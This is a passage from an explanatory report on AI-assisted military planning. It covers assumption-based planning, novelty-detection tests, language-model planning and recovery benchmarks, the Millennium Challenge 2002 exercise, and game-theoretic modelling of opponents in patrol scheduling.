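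Dewar had worked out the method with colleagues at RAND, a research institution, to help the U.S. Army plan up to 30 years ahead. It is a way of strengthening a plan that already exists. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in their report *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps, which fit a single night's river crossing too:

1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and Dewar's book calls such assumptions load-bearing. The brigade's plan assumes that the river will stay within its banks.
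2. Work out which of them could fail during the period of the plan. After weeks of rain, with an old dam upstream, this one could.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming less safe. The staff might pick a certain water level at a gauge below the dam.
4. Take shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds. The brigade could guard the dam, or ask its operators to lower the reservoir in the days before the crossing.
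5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The engineers could keep their floating bridge on high ground, away from both approach roads.

Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and planning for that world. Treating the failure as certain makes it harder for planners to dismiss it as unlikely. They also warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. If red learned that blue was watching the gauge, it could release a little water and delay the crossing by a night.

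Software can do much of this. It can watch a gauge, which is execution monitoring and produces the same false alarms. A search tool can remove each listed assumption in turn, plan again, and report how much worse the result is, which shows which assumptions are load-bearing. A simulator can compare hedging actions. But none of these programs can remove an assumption that nobody has represented, and the assumption that the banks were fixed was built into the map's format. A language model might do better, since it can read the whole plan and list what the plan depends on, including dams. It might also list 200 other things, and someone would have to decide which of them needed a signpost.

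There is little evidence on how many surprises the method prevents. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judged theirs a success because Army planners found it useful.

### SAIL-ON

DARPA created the SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to measure how software copes with events that its builders didn't know about. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the programme kept two groups apart. One produced novelties, ranging from new objects to changed rules and goals, and the other built agents to detect and cope with them.

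Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe one of the test settings, the board game Monopoly, in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. In each trial, an agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point the evaluators changed the game, perhaps by altering a rent or the order of the properties, and kept the change for the remaining games. The agent's builders did not know what the change would be or when it would come. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) adds that the agent had to signal once it was confident that something had changed.

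A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial. This rule is demanding, since an agent with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each game would have only an 8% chance of getting through 50 ordinary games without one. The evaluators measured recovery by how often the agent won after the change.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent did best on most measures. It looked only one move ahead, because a single roll of the dice could overturn a longer plan, and it valued each position using rents, dice probabilities and other quantities that it kept updating from what it observed. These are its results for the changes that the evaluators classed as hard:

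| Change to the game | Changes detected | Games won | Games won by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Values such as rents and mortgage rates | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Positions and colour sets of properties | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| New kinds of object or action | 48% | 29% | 43% |

Detecting a change and recovering from it turned out to be fairly separate. When properties moved, the agent correctly reported the change in only a third of trials, yet it won as often as before. It read the current layout from the board every turn, so it adapted without having to recognise that anything was new. When new kinds of object or action appeared, it reported the change more often but won only 29% of its games, barely above the 25% that four equal players would each win. Its formula could account for a different rent but not for a new kind of object or action. Similarly, the brigade's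 tool could handle a slower bridge by changing a number, but it has no way to represent a flood.

These results cover one game. The team that built the agent reported them in 2021, but an independent evaluator ran the tests. For comparison, human players scored above 80% on most of the novelties in *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles tested in the same way. In several puzzles, players who took longer to notice the change also adapted less well.

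*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) adapts the scoring to a simulated military mission. An agent gets 1 if it recognises what has changed and completes the mission, 0.5 if it understands the change well enough to justify calling the mission off, and 0 if it loses friendly forces without destroying the target or runs out of time. Many planners lack the option of calling a mission off, which would let a brigade halt short of the water and keep its vehicles, even though it failed to reach the junction.

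### Language models can now plan

For several years the standard evidence that language models could not plan came from PlanBench, a set of test problems that includes stacking blocks and delivering packages. In some versions the testers changed the meaningful names to see whether a model was reasoning or only recognising familiar words. Early models did badly even on small problems.

That evidence is out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, one of Google's smaller models, solved about 97% of the PlanBench problems in its tests unaided. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but with the paper's method, which uses a formal planning language, it solved every problem in three of the four sets and over 90% in the fourth. Capable models' unaided scores on PlanBench therefore still differ.

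Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems than PlanBench. Their block-stacking problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some of their problems need plans of over a thousand steps. They wrote new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers, and used a program to check whether each plan worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, and the best specialised planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-3.5, an early model from OpenAI, solved none in either form.

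A language model can now write a long, valid plan from a complete description of a problem. But in these tests the description was always correct, and nothing changed during execution.

### Repairing a plan after a surprise

Newer tests break the plan partway through. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine models everyday tasks such as looking up a share price, converting it to another currency and emailing the result. Each task required the model to call several software tools, and the researchers made one of them fail. Some failures produced an error message. In others, the tool returned an answer in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some failures were temporary, so trying again would work, and others were permanent.

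The models recovered more often when they got an error message. When their instructions warned that tools might fail, they recovered from 81% of temporary failures that produced an error message but only about 28% of silent ones. For permanent failures, the figures were 38% and about 18%. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong and about 6% when a tool failed silently. The warning raised that 6% to between 25% and 28%.

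Silent failures are more dangerous for a military staff than obvious ones. A dead radio link is easy to notice, but the summary with the wrong weight limit for the south bridge looked like any other. The warning helped considerably, which suggests that the models could have spotted some of the errors but hadn't been checking for them. Larger models won't necessarily fix this. Among the six models whose size Zhu and colleagues could compare, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points on recovery.

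*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the situation during a task rather than the tools. For instance, prices change while a model is booking the cheapest flight. The test includes only tasks in which the change broke the original plan. Some tasks became impossible, and the model then had to recognise this and tell the user. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models compared, succeeded in 35% of the 227 tasks.

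Hui and colleagues found three recurring errors, which match the steps of a repair quite closely. Models kept acting on information that was no longer true (a failure of detection), misread what had changed (a failure of explanation), and, after adapting, didn't check that the new plan had worked. The researchers then trained a small model on examples with these errors removed, and it reached 27%, level with a leading open model. However, its training tasks came from the same process as the test tasks, so both involved the same general kinds of disruption. The training improved contingency handling, but the result doesn't show that the model would do better with a kind of disruption that was absent from its training.

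Both tests used models from the first half of 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, and the newest would probably score higher. The gap between announced and silent failures may persist, because every model Zhu and colleagues tested had it.

New information can also arrive while a model is still working out its answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models updates partway through mathematics and programming problems. Performance fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. Under time pressure, some models stopped reasoning and gave a wrong answer. If there is time, a staff using such a model might do better to restart it with the new facts than to add them to a half-finished plan.

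Starting again, however, can discard parts of a plan that still work. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compared ways of fixing a travel itinerary when part of it became unavailable. When several things went wrong at once, making a completely new plan worked best, using a language model together with a program that checks constraints. When only one thing went wrong, repairing the affected part worked about as well overall and kept more of the original plan. A brigade has more reason than a tourist to keep what it can of the old plan, because hundreds of drivers already have their orders and every change has to reach them.

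### Plans that "self-heal"

Scale AI has proposed plans that "self-heal" as the battlefield changes, and these would need all four steps to work. In the company's design, as Tadross and Jonker describe it, agents respond to an anomaly from a poor sensor by pointing a better one at it. This amounts to requiring two monitors to agree, and it would remove many false alarms, provided that no single cause could make both sensors wrong. The overnight simulations would also test assumptions, but only those that the simulator can represent.

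Tadross and Jonker cite no test of self-healing, by Scale or by anyone independent. The closest published evidence comes from flight bookings, office tasks and board games, in which no enemy was trying to make the repair fail. Tadross and Jonker also introduce a scheme that separates promising but unproven capabilities from those ready for missions, but they don't say which group self-healing plans belong to.

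## Why is human behaviour in war hard to predict?

Human behaviour in war is hard to predict for three reasons. People vary, and even one's own soldiers don't always behave consistently. The enemy is trying to make the plan fail and adapts to attempts to predict it. There have also been too few wars to teach a model much. These problems need different remedies. More data would help a good deal with variation among people, but it could make things worse against a clever opponent.

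### People vary

Human behaviour in war is hard to predict partly because people react differently to the same conditions. Suppose a brigade's timetable is based on an average of 200 vehicles an hour crossing a bridge. Drivers who have gone two nights without sleep leave longer gaps, and under shellfire some stop while others speed up. Commanders vary too. If the bridge is destroyed, one battalion commander might turn south at once while another waits for permission, perhaps because his army blames officers who act on their own. Neither works through every option. People who are short of time and information tend to take the first choice that looks good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality.

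A planner can allow for this sort of variation by putting a spread around each average, provided that somebody has measured it. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a National Research Council review requested by the Pentagon's modelling and simulation office, found good data on how fast soldiers walk and tanks drive, but little on how long a message takes to get from one headquarters to the next. For the brigade, message times may matter more than speeds, because they determine how soon drivers learn of a change of route.

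Written doctrine helps somewhat with prediction, since it describes what a force is supposed to do. But as the National Research Council pointed out, real forces depart from doctrine. Some don't know it well enough to follow it, and others deliberately ignore it to upset an enemy's expectations.

### Opponents adapt

Suppose red has guarded the north bridge on nine of the last ten nights. A program that counts past behaviour gives a 90% chance that red will guard it again, and recommends that blue use the south bridge. If red knows that blue plans this way, it can create this pattern deliberately and then wait at the south bridge. The forecast would then fail even though the program's record is accurate, because red expected blue to act on it. Forecasts of natural floods don't have this problem, because the chance of a flood is the same whether or not the brigade reads the forecast.

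Collecting more of the same data wouldn't help. After a hundred nights at the north bridge, the program would give its answer a higher probability, and the ambush would be more likely to work. Red may even accept a slightly worse position because blue is less likely to expect it there. Game-theoretic models are meant to capture this kind of reasoning.

### Wars are few

Human behaviour in war is hard to predict partly because planners have few similar cases to learn from. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts daily, but a staff planning an opposed river crossing may have no comparable case from the past decade, and the older ones involved different weapons. The records are also patchy, because units write their reports afterwards, often from memory, and the losing side's reasons for its decisions may never become known.

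A short record cannot rule out even a fairly large risk. Suppose the staff finds 20 comparable crossings, and the enemy opened a dam in none of them. If the true chance were 14% per crossing, a record like this would still occur about one time in twenty. Lowering that 14% to 1% by the same standard would take about 300 comparable crossings without a dam being opened, which is more than any army has on file.

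Armies use exercises and simulations to make up for the shortage of data. These produce plenty of data, but someone has to decide how the enemy in them behaves, and an American exercise in 2002 led to a long argument about who should decide that.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the United States had held. Congress ordered the experiment, which involved over 13,500 service members at 25 locations. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million. Live troops took part alongside simulated ones, and the organisers linked 42 simulation programs to create a single battlefield.

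The scenario was set in 2007, in an unnamed Middle Eastern country with a weak government. A rogue general controlled more than half the territory, had ties to several terrorist groups and held chemical weapons. Blue's task force was to defeat him using a concept called rapid decisive operations. It also had a model of its opponent, which people had built by hand using a new intelligence method called operational net assessment. The model pooled what several agencies knew about the enemy's forces, politics and economy and arranged it by cause and effect, so that a commander could see the likely effects of each action.

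Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played the rogue general. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024. He writes that he had no access to blue's information and hid his intentions even from the diplomat who played the head of his own country's government.

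Van Riper explains why he attacked first. The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption. Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf and then issued a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks but failed. On 26 July he rehearsed his attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and blue did not react. When a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, he saw no option but to strike first.

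He had arranged his communications so that blue could not listen in. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to pilots with flashing lights instead of radio. His subordinates, who had known one another for years, worked from broad orders that told them what to achieve. The attack combined aircraft, ships and missiles. According to the National Security Archive, it defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, partly with weapons launched from commercial ships. National Security Journal's *The Time a U.S. General Sank His Own Navy's Aircraft Carrier* gives the losses as 16 ships and 20,000 people.

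The controllers then ruled that blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they worked backwards from the smallest number of ships blue needed to continue.

Even before the attack, red was not free to act. The controllers barred it from starting any significant offensive action between 21:00 and 09:00, and from interfering with blue's forces on their way to the Gulf. On 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and began giving instructions to his chief of staff. Controllers had red switch on air defence radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. On 5 August blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also couldn't find the rogue general. The controllers scripted his location every day until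 9 August, when blue's special forces killed him as planned. According to an Army Times report repeated by Nextgov (2002), Van Riper had already quit midway through the exercise because others were countermanding his orders.

### The organisers' defence

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, and Major General Dean Cash, who ran its experiments, answered the criticism at a September press briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). They mainly argued that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, which tests an idea, rather than an exercise, which tests how well trained a force is. The people running an experiment may need to step in so that the idea gets tested at all. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew the same distinction.

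Using live troops had also limited the exercise, because transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real task force would have waited or landed somewhere else, but the one in the exercise could do neither.

Kernan also attributed the loss of the fleet to the conditions of the exercise. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the shore, and the simulation moved the simulated fleet to match, so ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon were within sight of the enemy. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the program was designed for conventional war at sea, and in crowded waters the systems fired on civilian aircraft and ships.

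This is a good reason not to treat the sinking as a forecast of a real battle. Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer made a partial check by counting the losses again, after the discovery of a fault that had stopped blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. Leaving out every hit by such a missile reduced the number of ships lost by only one. But the recount did not account for how the losses might have changed if the fleet had been back over the horizon.

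Putting the ships back was reasonable, because thousands of people were there for three weeks and needed something to do. Taking away red's decisions is harder to defend, because the experiment was meant to show whether a concept would work against an enemy. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome. He also said that he regretted using the phrase "free play", and he had good reason to, since War on the Rocks quotes him promising on the eve of the event that red "has the ability to win here". Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that teachers of wargaming have used Millennium Challenge for over a decade as an example of how not to design a game. Anderson is not a neutral source, since he served on the red team.

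### The opponent that blue expected

Blue had evidence that the attack was coming. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary from 15 July, according to which red's flights over water were consistent with training to hit a valuable American ship with several kinds of missile at almost the same time. According to Cash, the organisers, who could see both sides, knew that red was about to strike, and blue's commander also sensed it, but his staff had "absolutely no idea". Cash accepted that operational net assessment had failed.

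The same thing happened with communications. The database recorded that red relied on couriers, yet blue kept attacking red's networks as though this would force red's officers onto telephones that blue could tap. The controllers made the same assumption when they used a program to calculate the effects of those attacks, and they dropped it only after detailed briefings on how red really worked. Van Riper calls this mirror imaging, which means expecting the enemy to do what you would do. Blue's trouble came less from missing data than from modelling red as if its officers would behave like Americans.

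On 29 July, Van Riper announced that he would use nerve gas if blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it, saying that it did not fit the general's "persona". Cash defended the refusal in September, saying that the organisers had put a lot of work into the character and that Van Riper hadn't played it. Van Riper's report says that the persona he was given clearly included using chemical weapons in exactly that case. Kernan gave a more practical reason for the refusal, the 36 hours of aircraft time. Whoever was right about the persona, Van Riper chose a move that the organisers' model of him excluded, and they overruled him. A software opponent that can only choose from a list of moves is always restricted in this way.

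Millennium Challenge was a single event, with no second run for comparison. It does not show that a real enemy in Van Riper's position would have made the same moves. He was an American general who knew how American forces fight, and Kernan remarked that he also knew exactly when blue would have to do certain things, which may have helped him. The event also did not compare methods of modelling an opponent. It does show that a well-funded staff can have the right facts about an enemy and still wrongly predict his behaviour.

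Cash said that two years earlier he had pictured a "smart box" that would take a problem from an officer and return courses of action. After trying to put numbers on the effects of diplomacy and economic pressure, he had come to think that the method was useless without a commander's judgement.

### Checking a model of people

Judging the accuracy of a model of the enemy requires comparing it with real behaviour. The National Research Council calls this validation and distinguishes it from verification, which means checking the program for errors. A simulation can run exactly as its programmers intended and still misrepresent how the enemy behaves.

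A National Research Council panel described several ways to validate a model. The weakest, grounding, only shows that the model's assumptions are reasonable. Calibration adjusts the model until its output fits real data. The strictest compares the model's predictions with real outcomes statistically. In 1998 the best-tested military models dealt with the human body and a few weapons. Few models of individual fighters or units had passed a statistical comparison, and many had only been grounded. Developers often took their numbers mainly from expert judgement, which the panel thought should be the last resort because experts are biased and imprecise. The panel saw very little quality control.

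The panel also concluded that nobody can validate models this complex for every situation, so each one needs testing for its intended use. This makes a planning tool's task easier than it might seem, because a tool that compares two COAs only has to rank the better one higher, while a model that predicts actual casualties has to get the numbers right. The brigade's tool could be wrong about how long both crossings take and still be useful if it reliably picks the faster one.

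Showing that a model does better than chance takes more cases than most staffs will ever have. Suppose a model picks the better of two courses of action 70% of the time. A tester needs about 37 independent cases to distinguish it from a coin toss, with a one-in-twenty risk of passing a useless model and a four-in-five chance of passing this one. The tester also has to know which course of action would have been better in each case, but an army carries out only one of them.

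The panel suggested using records from training centres, where real units fight a live opposing force. Cash, who had commanded the Army's National Training Center, said that individual soldiers in the opposing force there can act freely, but their commander can't, because his job is to create the conditions that the visiting unit needs to practise. Such records may be good evidence of how a tank crew reacts under pressure, but they mostly show an enemy commander doing what the trainers wanted. An AI model trained on them would have the same weakness, yet it might well score highly when tested on more records from the same centre.

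In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of RAND argued that the Pentagon was relying more and more on large combat models without doing enough research on combat to know whether their contents were sound. Better software and faster networks did not make up for the missing research. In Millennium Challenge, for example, 42 linked programs worked together well enough to run a three-week simulated war, but linking them also meant using a model of ships' defences in waters it had not been built for.

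*Behavioral Modeling and Simulation*, the National Research Council's 2008 follow-up study, looked at models of individuals, organisations and whole societies. It recommended that research programmes begin by defining challenge problems with military users, and state what would count as success before any modelling starts. They should also specify whether a model is meant to forecast, to explain or only to suggest possibilities, and what someone might do based on its results. This is sensible advice for AI planning tools too. A red agent that finds an attack nobody had considered is useful even if its probability estimates are worthless, as long as the staff don't use them.

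### What can be predicted

An enemy's behaviour is still partly predictable. Red's tanks need fuel, roads and time. If the nearest reserve is 90 kilometres from the junction and columns average 30 kilometres an hour at night, it can't arrive in less than three hours, whatever its commander decides. Terrain limits the enemy's options further. In the Deep Green design study, 16 options were enough to cover the enemy's attack, few enough for a staff to look at each. Doctrine and training also limit the options, because a unit that has never practised a night crossing is unlikely to try its first one under fire.

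Limits like these make some predictions very safe, as long as blue is right about what red has. They are less useful for predicting which of the remaining options red will choose, or when. In Millennium Challenge, blue knew that red had aircraft, ships and missiles, but failed to predict the day red would use them together.

Large numbers also make prediction easier. If each of the brigade's 960 vehicles has a 3% chance of breaking down during the night, a planner can't know which ones will, but can expect about 29 breakdowns, and on 19 nights out of 20 the total will fall between roughly 18 and 39. The planner can set aside recovery trucks on that basis. The calculation assumes that breakdowns are independent, which is reasonable for worn-out gearboxes but less so for fear, since one crew that abandons its vehicle may start others doing the same. This method can't predict the red commander's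 decision about the dam, because a single person makes that decision once.

Some people are good at forecasting political events, although most experts are not. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. But in a later tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, his team found that about an hour's training in probability made ordinary volunteers noticeably more accurate. The best 2%, whom the team called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead from one year to the next, so their success wasn't just luck.

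Language models are catching up with superforecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives models and people questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute projected that models would draw level in late 2026, give or take about a year. Models have improved a lot since that comparison, so the best may be level already.

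This is evidence that people and software can predict some human behaviour, including the behaviour of governments at war. A staff with weeks to prepare could use a well-tested estimate of how likely a neighbouring country is to close its border by June. The river crossing is harder to forecast. Most forecasting questions concern public events, and the people involved rarely see the forecasts or have a reason to prove them wrong, but Red's commander has a strong reason to do so. An officer would also have to think of the dam before anyone could ask a forecaster about it.

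## How do planners model an opponent, and what happens when the model is wrong?

Suppose the brigade has crossed the river and its supplies now follow over both bridges. Each night red raids one bridge, and blue has one company free, which can guard only one of them. If red raids the guarded bridge, blue loses nothing. If red raids the unguarded bridge, blue loses 1 unit of supplies at the south bridge or 3 at the north bridge, which carries more traffic. Red picks its target without knowing where the company is that night.

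| Blue's loss | Red attacks north | Red attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue guards north | 0 | 1 |
| Blue guards south | 3 | 0 |

A staff normally prepares for both the most dangerous thing the enemy could do and the most likely. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else decides, has an exact version of each approach.

### The safe strategy

If blue guards north every night, red will notice and attack south, and blue will lose 1 a night. If blue guards south every night, it will lose 3. It can do better by choosing at random. Let *q* be the share of nights on which the company guards north. A raid on the north bridge then costs 3 × (1 − *q*) on average, and a raid on the south bridge costs *q*. Red will pick the bridge with the higher figure, so blue wants that figure to be as low as possible, which happens when the two are equal:

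3 × (1 − *q*) = *q*, so *q* = 0.75

If blue guards north on 75% of nights, its expected loss is 0.75 a night, whichever bridge red attacks. Game theorists call this the minimax strategy because it minimises the maximum expected loss. It works even if red learns the percentage, as long as red can't tell which bridge blue will guard on a given night. The company commander could draw a playing card each evening and guard south only if it is a spade.

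Red can similarly calculate that if it attacks north on 25% of nights, it can expect to inflict a loss of 0.75 wherever the company is. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy, and game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

The strategy is safe only against the attacks in the table, and only if the table's numbers are right. If red crosses by boat or attacks both bridges at once, the 0.75 no longer applies. If the brigade's fuel line runs over the south bridge, so that the loss there is really 4, a blue force that still guards north on 75% of nights has an expected loss of 3 if red attacks south.

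### Betting on a forecast

Suppose the records show that red has gone south on 90% of nights. Blue can then play a best response, the strategy that does best against one particular opponent strategy, by guarding south every night. Red gets through only on the 10% of nights when it goes north, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 a night, less than half the loss from playing safe. But if red switches to the north bridge, blue loses 3 a night until it notices.

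Let *P* be the probability that the forecast holds, and suppose that otherwise red attacks north. Guarding south is as good as playing safe when

0.3 × *P* + 3 × (1 − *P*) = 0.75, so *P* = 0.833

The bet is therefore worth making only if blue is more than about 83% sure of its forecast. A small error in the forecast does little harm. If red actually goes south on 85% of nights, blue loses 0.45, and guarding south remains the better choice until the true rate falls to 75%. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the same point about games in general, that a slightly wrong model makes a best response only slightly worse.

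Planners can easily make larger errors, though, when the record is short. An enemy who really goes south on 75% of nights has about a one in four chance of doing so at least nine times in a ten-night record.

Red may also have created the record on purpose, to draw the company away from the north bridge. Each raid on the guarded south bridge achieves nothing, so after nine such nights red would do better than if it had played the equilibrium from the start only by hitting the unguarded north bridge on more than three nights before blue reacted. But one night, such as the night before an offensive, can matter far more than the rest, and a single successful raid that night could make up for weeks of failed ones.

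### Opponents who make mistakes

Minimax assumes an opponent who always finds the move that hurts most. Quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey set out in 1995, assumes that people usually choose better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. The probability that red attacks target *t* is

P(*t*) = e^(λ × U(*t*)) / sum over every target *s* of e^(λ × U(*s*))

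where U(*t*) is the value to red of attacking *t*, and λ (lambda) measures how reliably red picks the better target. If λ is 0, red chooses at random. As λ grows, red's choices approach perfect rationality.

Suppose blue guards the north bridge on 60% of nights. An attack on the north bridge is then worth 1.2 to red, and an attack on the south bridge is worth 0.6. A perfectly rational red would always attack north. With λ at 1, red attacks north with probability 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.82), or 65%.

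Blue's best strategy against this red is to guard north on about 88% of nights, since red will sometimes attack the more heavily guarded bridge by mistake. Blue's expected loss falls from 0.75 to 0.69, but rises to 0.88 if red is smarter than expected and always goes south. Both the gain and the risk are small, and this strategy is much less of a gamble than guarding south every night. λ is hard to estimate. It has to come from data on how people choose, and it combines the many reasons people choose irregularly into one number.

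### Between safety and exploitation

Planners can also limit the risk by assigning a probability to the forecast being right. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines a restricted Nash response for a player who believes that the opponent will follow a fixed forecast with probability *p*, and will otherwise play rationally, knowing what the player believes. The player chooses the strategy that does best across both possibilities. This is the minimax strategy when *p* is 0 and the best response to the forecast when *p* is 1.

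For the two bridges, blue has to minimise

*p* × (0.3 + 0.6*q*) + (1 − *p*) × max[3 × (1 − *q*), *q*]

The first part is blue's loss if red goes south on 90% of nights, and the second is its loss if red picks whichever bridge is worse for blue. For any *p* below 83%, the restricted Nash response is to guard north on 75% of nights, and for any *p* above 83% it is to guard south every night. So in a game this small, it jumps straight from the safest plan to full reliance on the forecast. The trade-off between the two is constant, with each 0.1 reduction in blue's loss if the forecast is right adding 0.5 to its loss if red picks the worse bridge.

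| Nights guarding north | Expected loss if the forecast is right | Expected loss if red always picks the worse bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 1.80 |
| None | 0.30 | 3.00 |

A commander could still choose one of the middle rows by setting a limit on the worst case and picking the best response to the forecast from the strategies that stay within it. With a limit of 1.2, the company would guard north on 60% of nights. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that this method is equivalent to a restricted Nash response.

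Larger games offer a better trade-off between gain and risk, because some changes in strategy exploit the forecast a lot and add little risk, and a player can make those first. The method's inventors tested it in poker. According to *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation*, they typically set *p* at 0.95 or 0.99 and gained almost as much as with a full best response, while risking much smaller losses. Full best responses are useful for measuring how weak a strategy is, but *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) calls them "brittle in game play".

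*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes starting with a low *p* and raising it as evidence about the opponent builds up, so that a program first plays near the equilibrium and gradually moves towards exploiting the opponent. That suits poker, where the same two players may meet thousands of times. A brigade that crosses a river once would have to stay near the equilibrium or rely on records of other battles to justify a higher *p*.

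### Patrols at airports and harbours

Several American security agencies have used calculations like these to schedule patrols. At Los Angeles airport, a program called ARMOR chose random times and places for road checkpoints and dog patrols, and another, IRIS, scheduled air marshals on international flights. Both used a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker watches it before choosing a target. For the two bridges, this gives the same 75%. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the two approaches also agree across a wide class of security games, so the defender often doesn't need to know how closely the attacker has been watching.

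ARMOR and IRIS assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The U.S. Coast Guard's PROTECT system, which has planned boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011, used quantal response instead. An, Shieh and colleagues believed it was the first system in real use to do so (*PROTECT*, 2012). Risk analysts gave each target in the port a value based on economic damage and loss of life. The program calculated how often to use each possible patrol, given how long boats would spend in each area and how likely they were to catch an attacker there. For simplicity, the first version assumed that any loss to the defender was an equal gain for the attacker, though earlier systems had allowed for attackers who would welcome the publicity of even a failed attack.

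In simulations, PROTECT's schedules performed better than those built for a perfectly rational attacker when the target values were wrong, the attacker misread the patrols, or boats didn't follow the schedule exactly. The Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed.

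None of this shows whether real attackers choose targets as the model predicts, because a port that nobody attacks produces no data on their choices. An and colleagues had mock attackers compare the patrols before and after PROTECT. That comparison at least involved people looking for gaps, though not actual terrorists.

The better evidence comes from laboratory games. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) covers 11,102 games played by 547 people. In the main game, three guards protected eight targets, like the terminals at Los Angeles airport, and the player picked one to attack. Players saw the chance that a guard covered each target, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. Most players were online workers, who were paid a dollar plus a bonus for doing well.

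The researchers wanted to settle whether modelling the attacker was worthwhile. In an earlier comparison, quantal response had performed worse than a robust method called MATCH, even with plenty of data. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, without trying to predict the mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that people don't calculate expected values, so they replaced the value in the quantal response formula with a simple weighted sum:

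U(*t*) = −9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games. The chance of a guard mattered most by far. Raising it from 20% to 50% put players off about as much as cutting the reward by eight points, in a game where the largest reward was ten. The researchers then tested the predictions on 100 other sets of rewards and penalties. The new formula fitted the players' choices in 51% of them, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. A longer formula with two more weights fitted only 44%.

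Against MATCH, the new model gave the defender significantly better results in 13 of 22 games and significantly worse results in one. The researchers then gave MATCH the same weighted sum and a better setting for its safety limit, and most of that advantage disappeared. The new model now did significantly better in 5 games and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 14. So the gain came largely from knowing what people pay attention to, and a cautious method could use that knowledge almost as well as one that predicted each choice.

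Nguyen and colleagues also tested current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These participants were more rational than the online workers, but the model still beat a strategy designed for perfectly rational attackers and, to a lesser extent, MATCH. This is encouraging because the model's weights came from ordinary people and still worked on professionals. But the professionals could see every probability on the screen and only had to choose from eight targets.

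People make different mistakes when they have less information. *Stackelberg vs. Nash* reports an experiment in which the attackers had seen only a few of the defender's moves. A defender did better by assuming that such attackers lean towards thinking every target is equally protected, a habit known as anchoring. Researchers are still working on what to do when the model of the attacker is wrong, and *Beyond Best Response* (2026) treats quantal response as protection against such errors.

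### Diplomacy and Cicero

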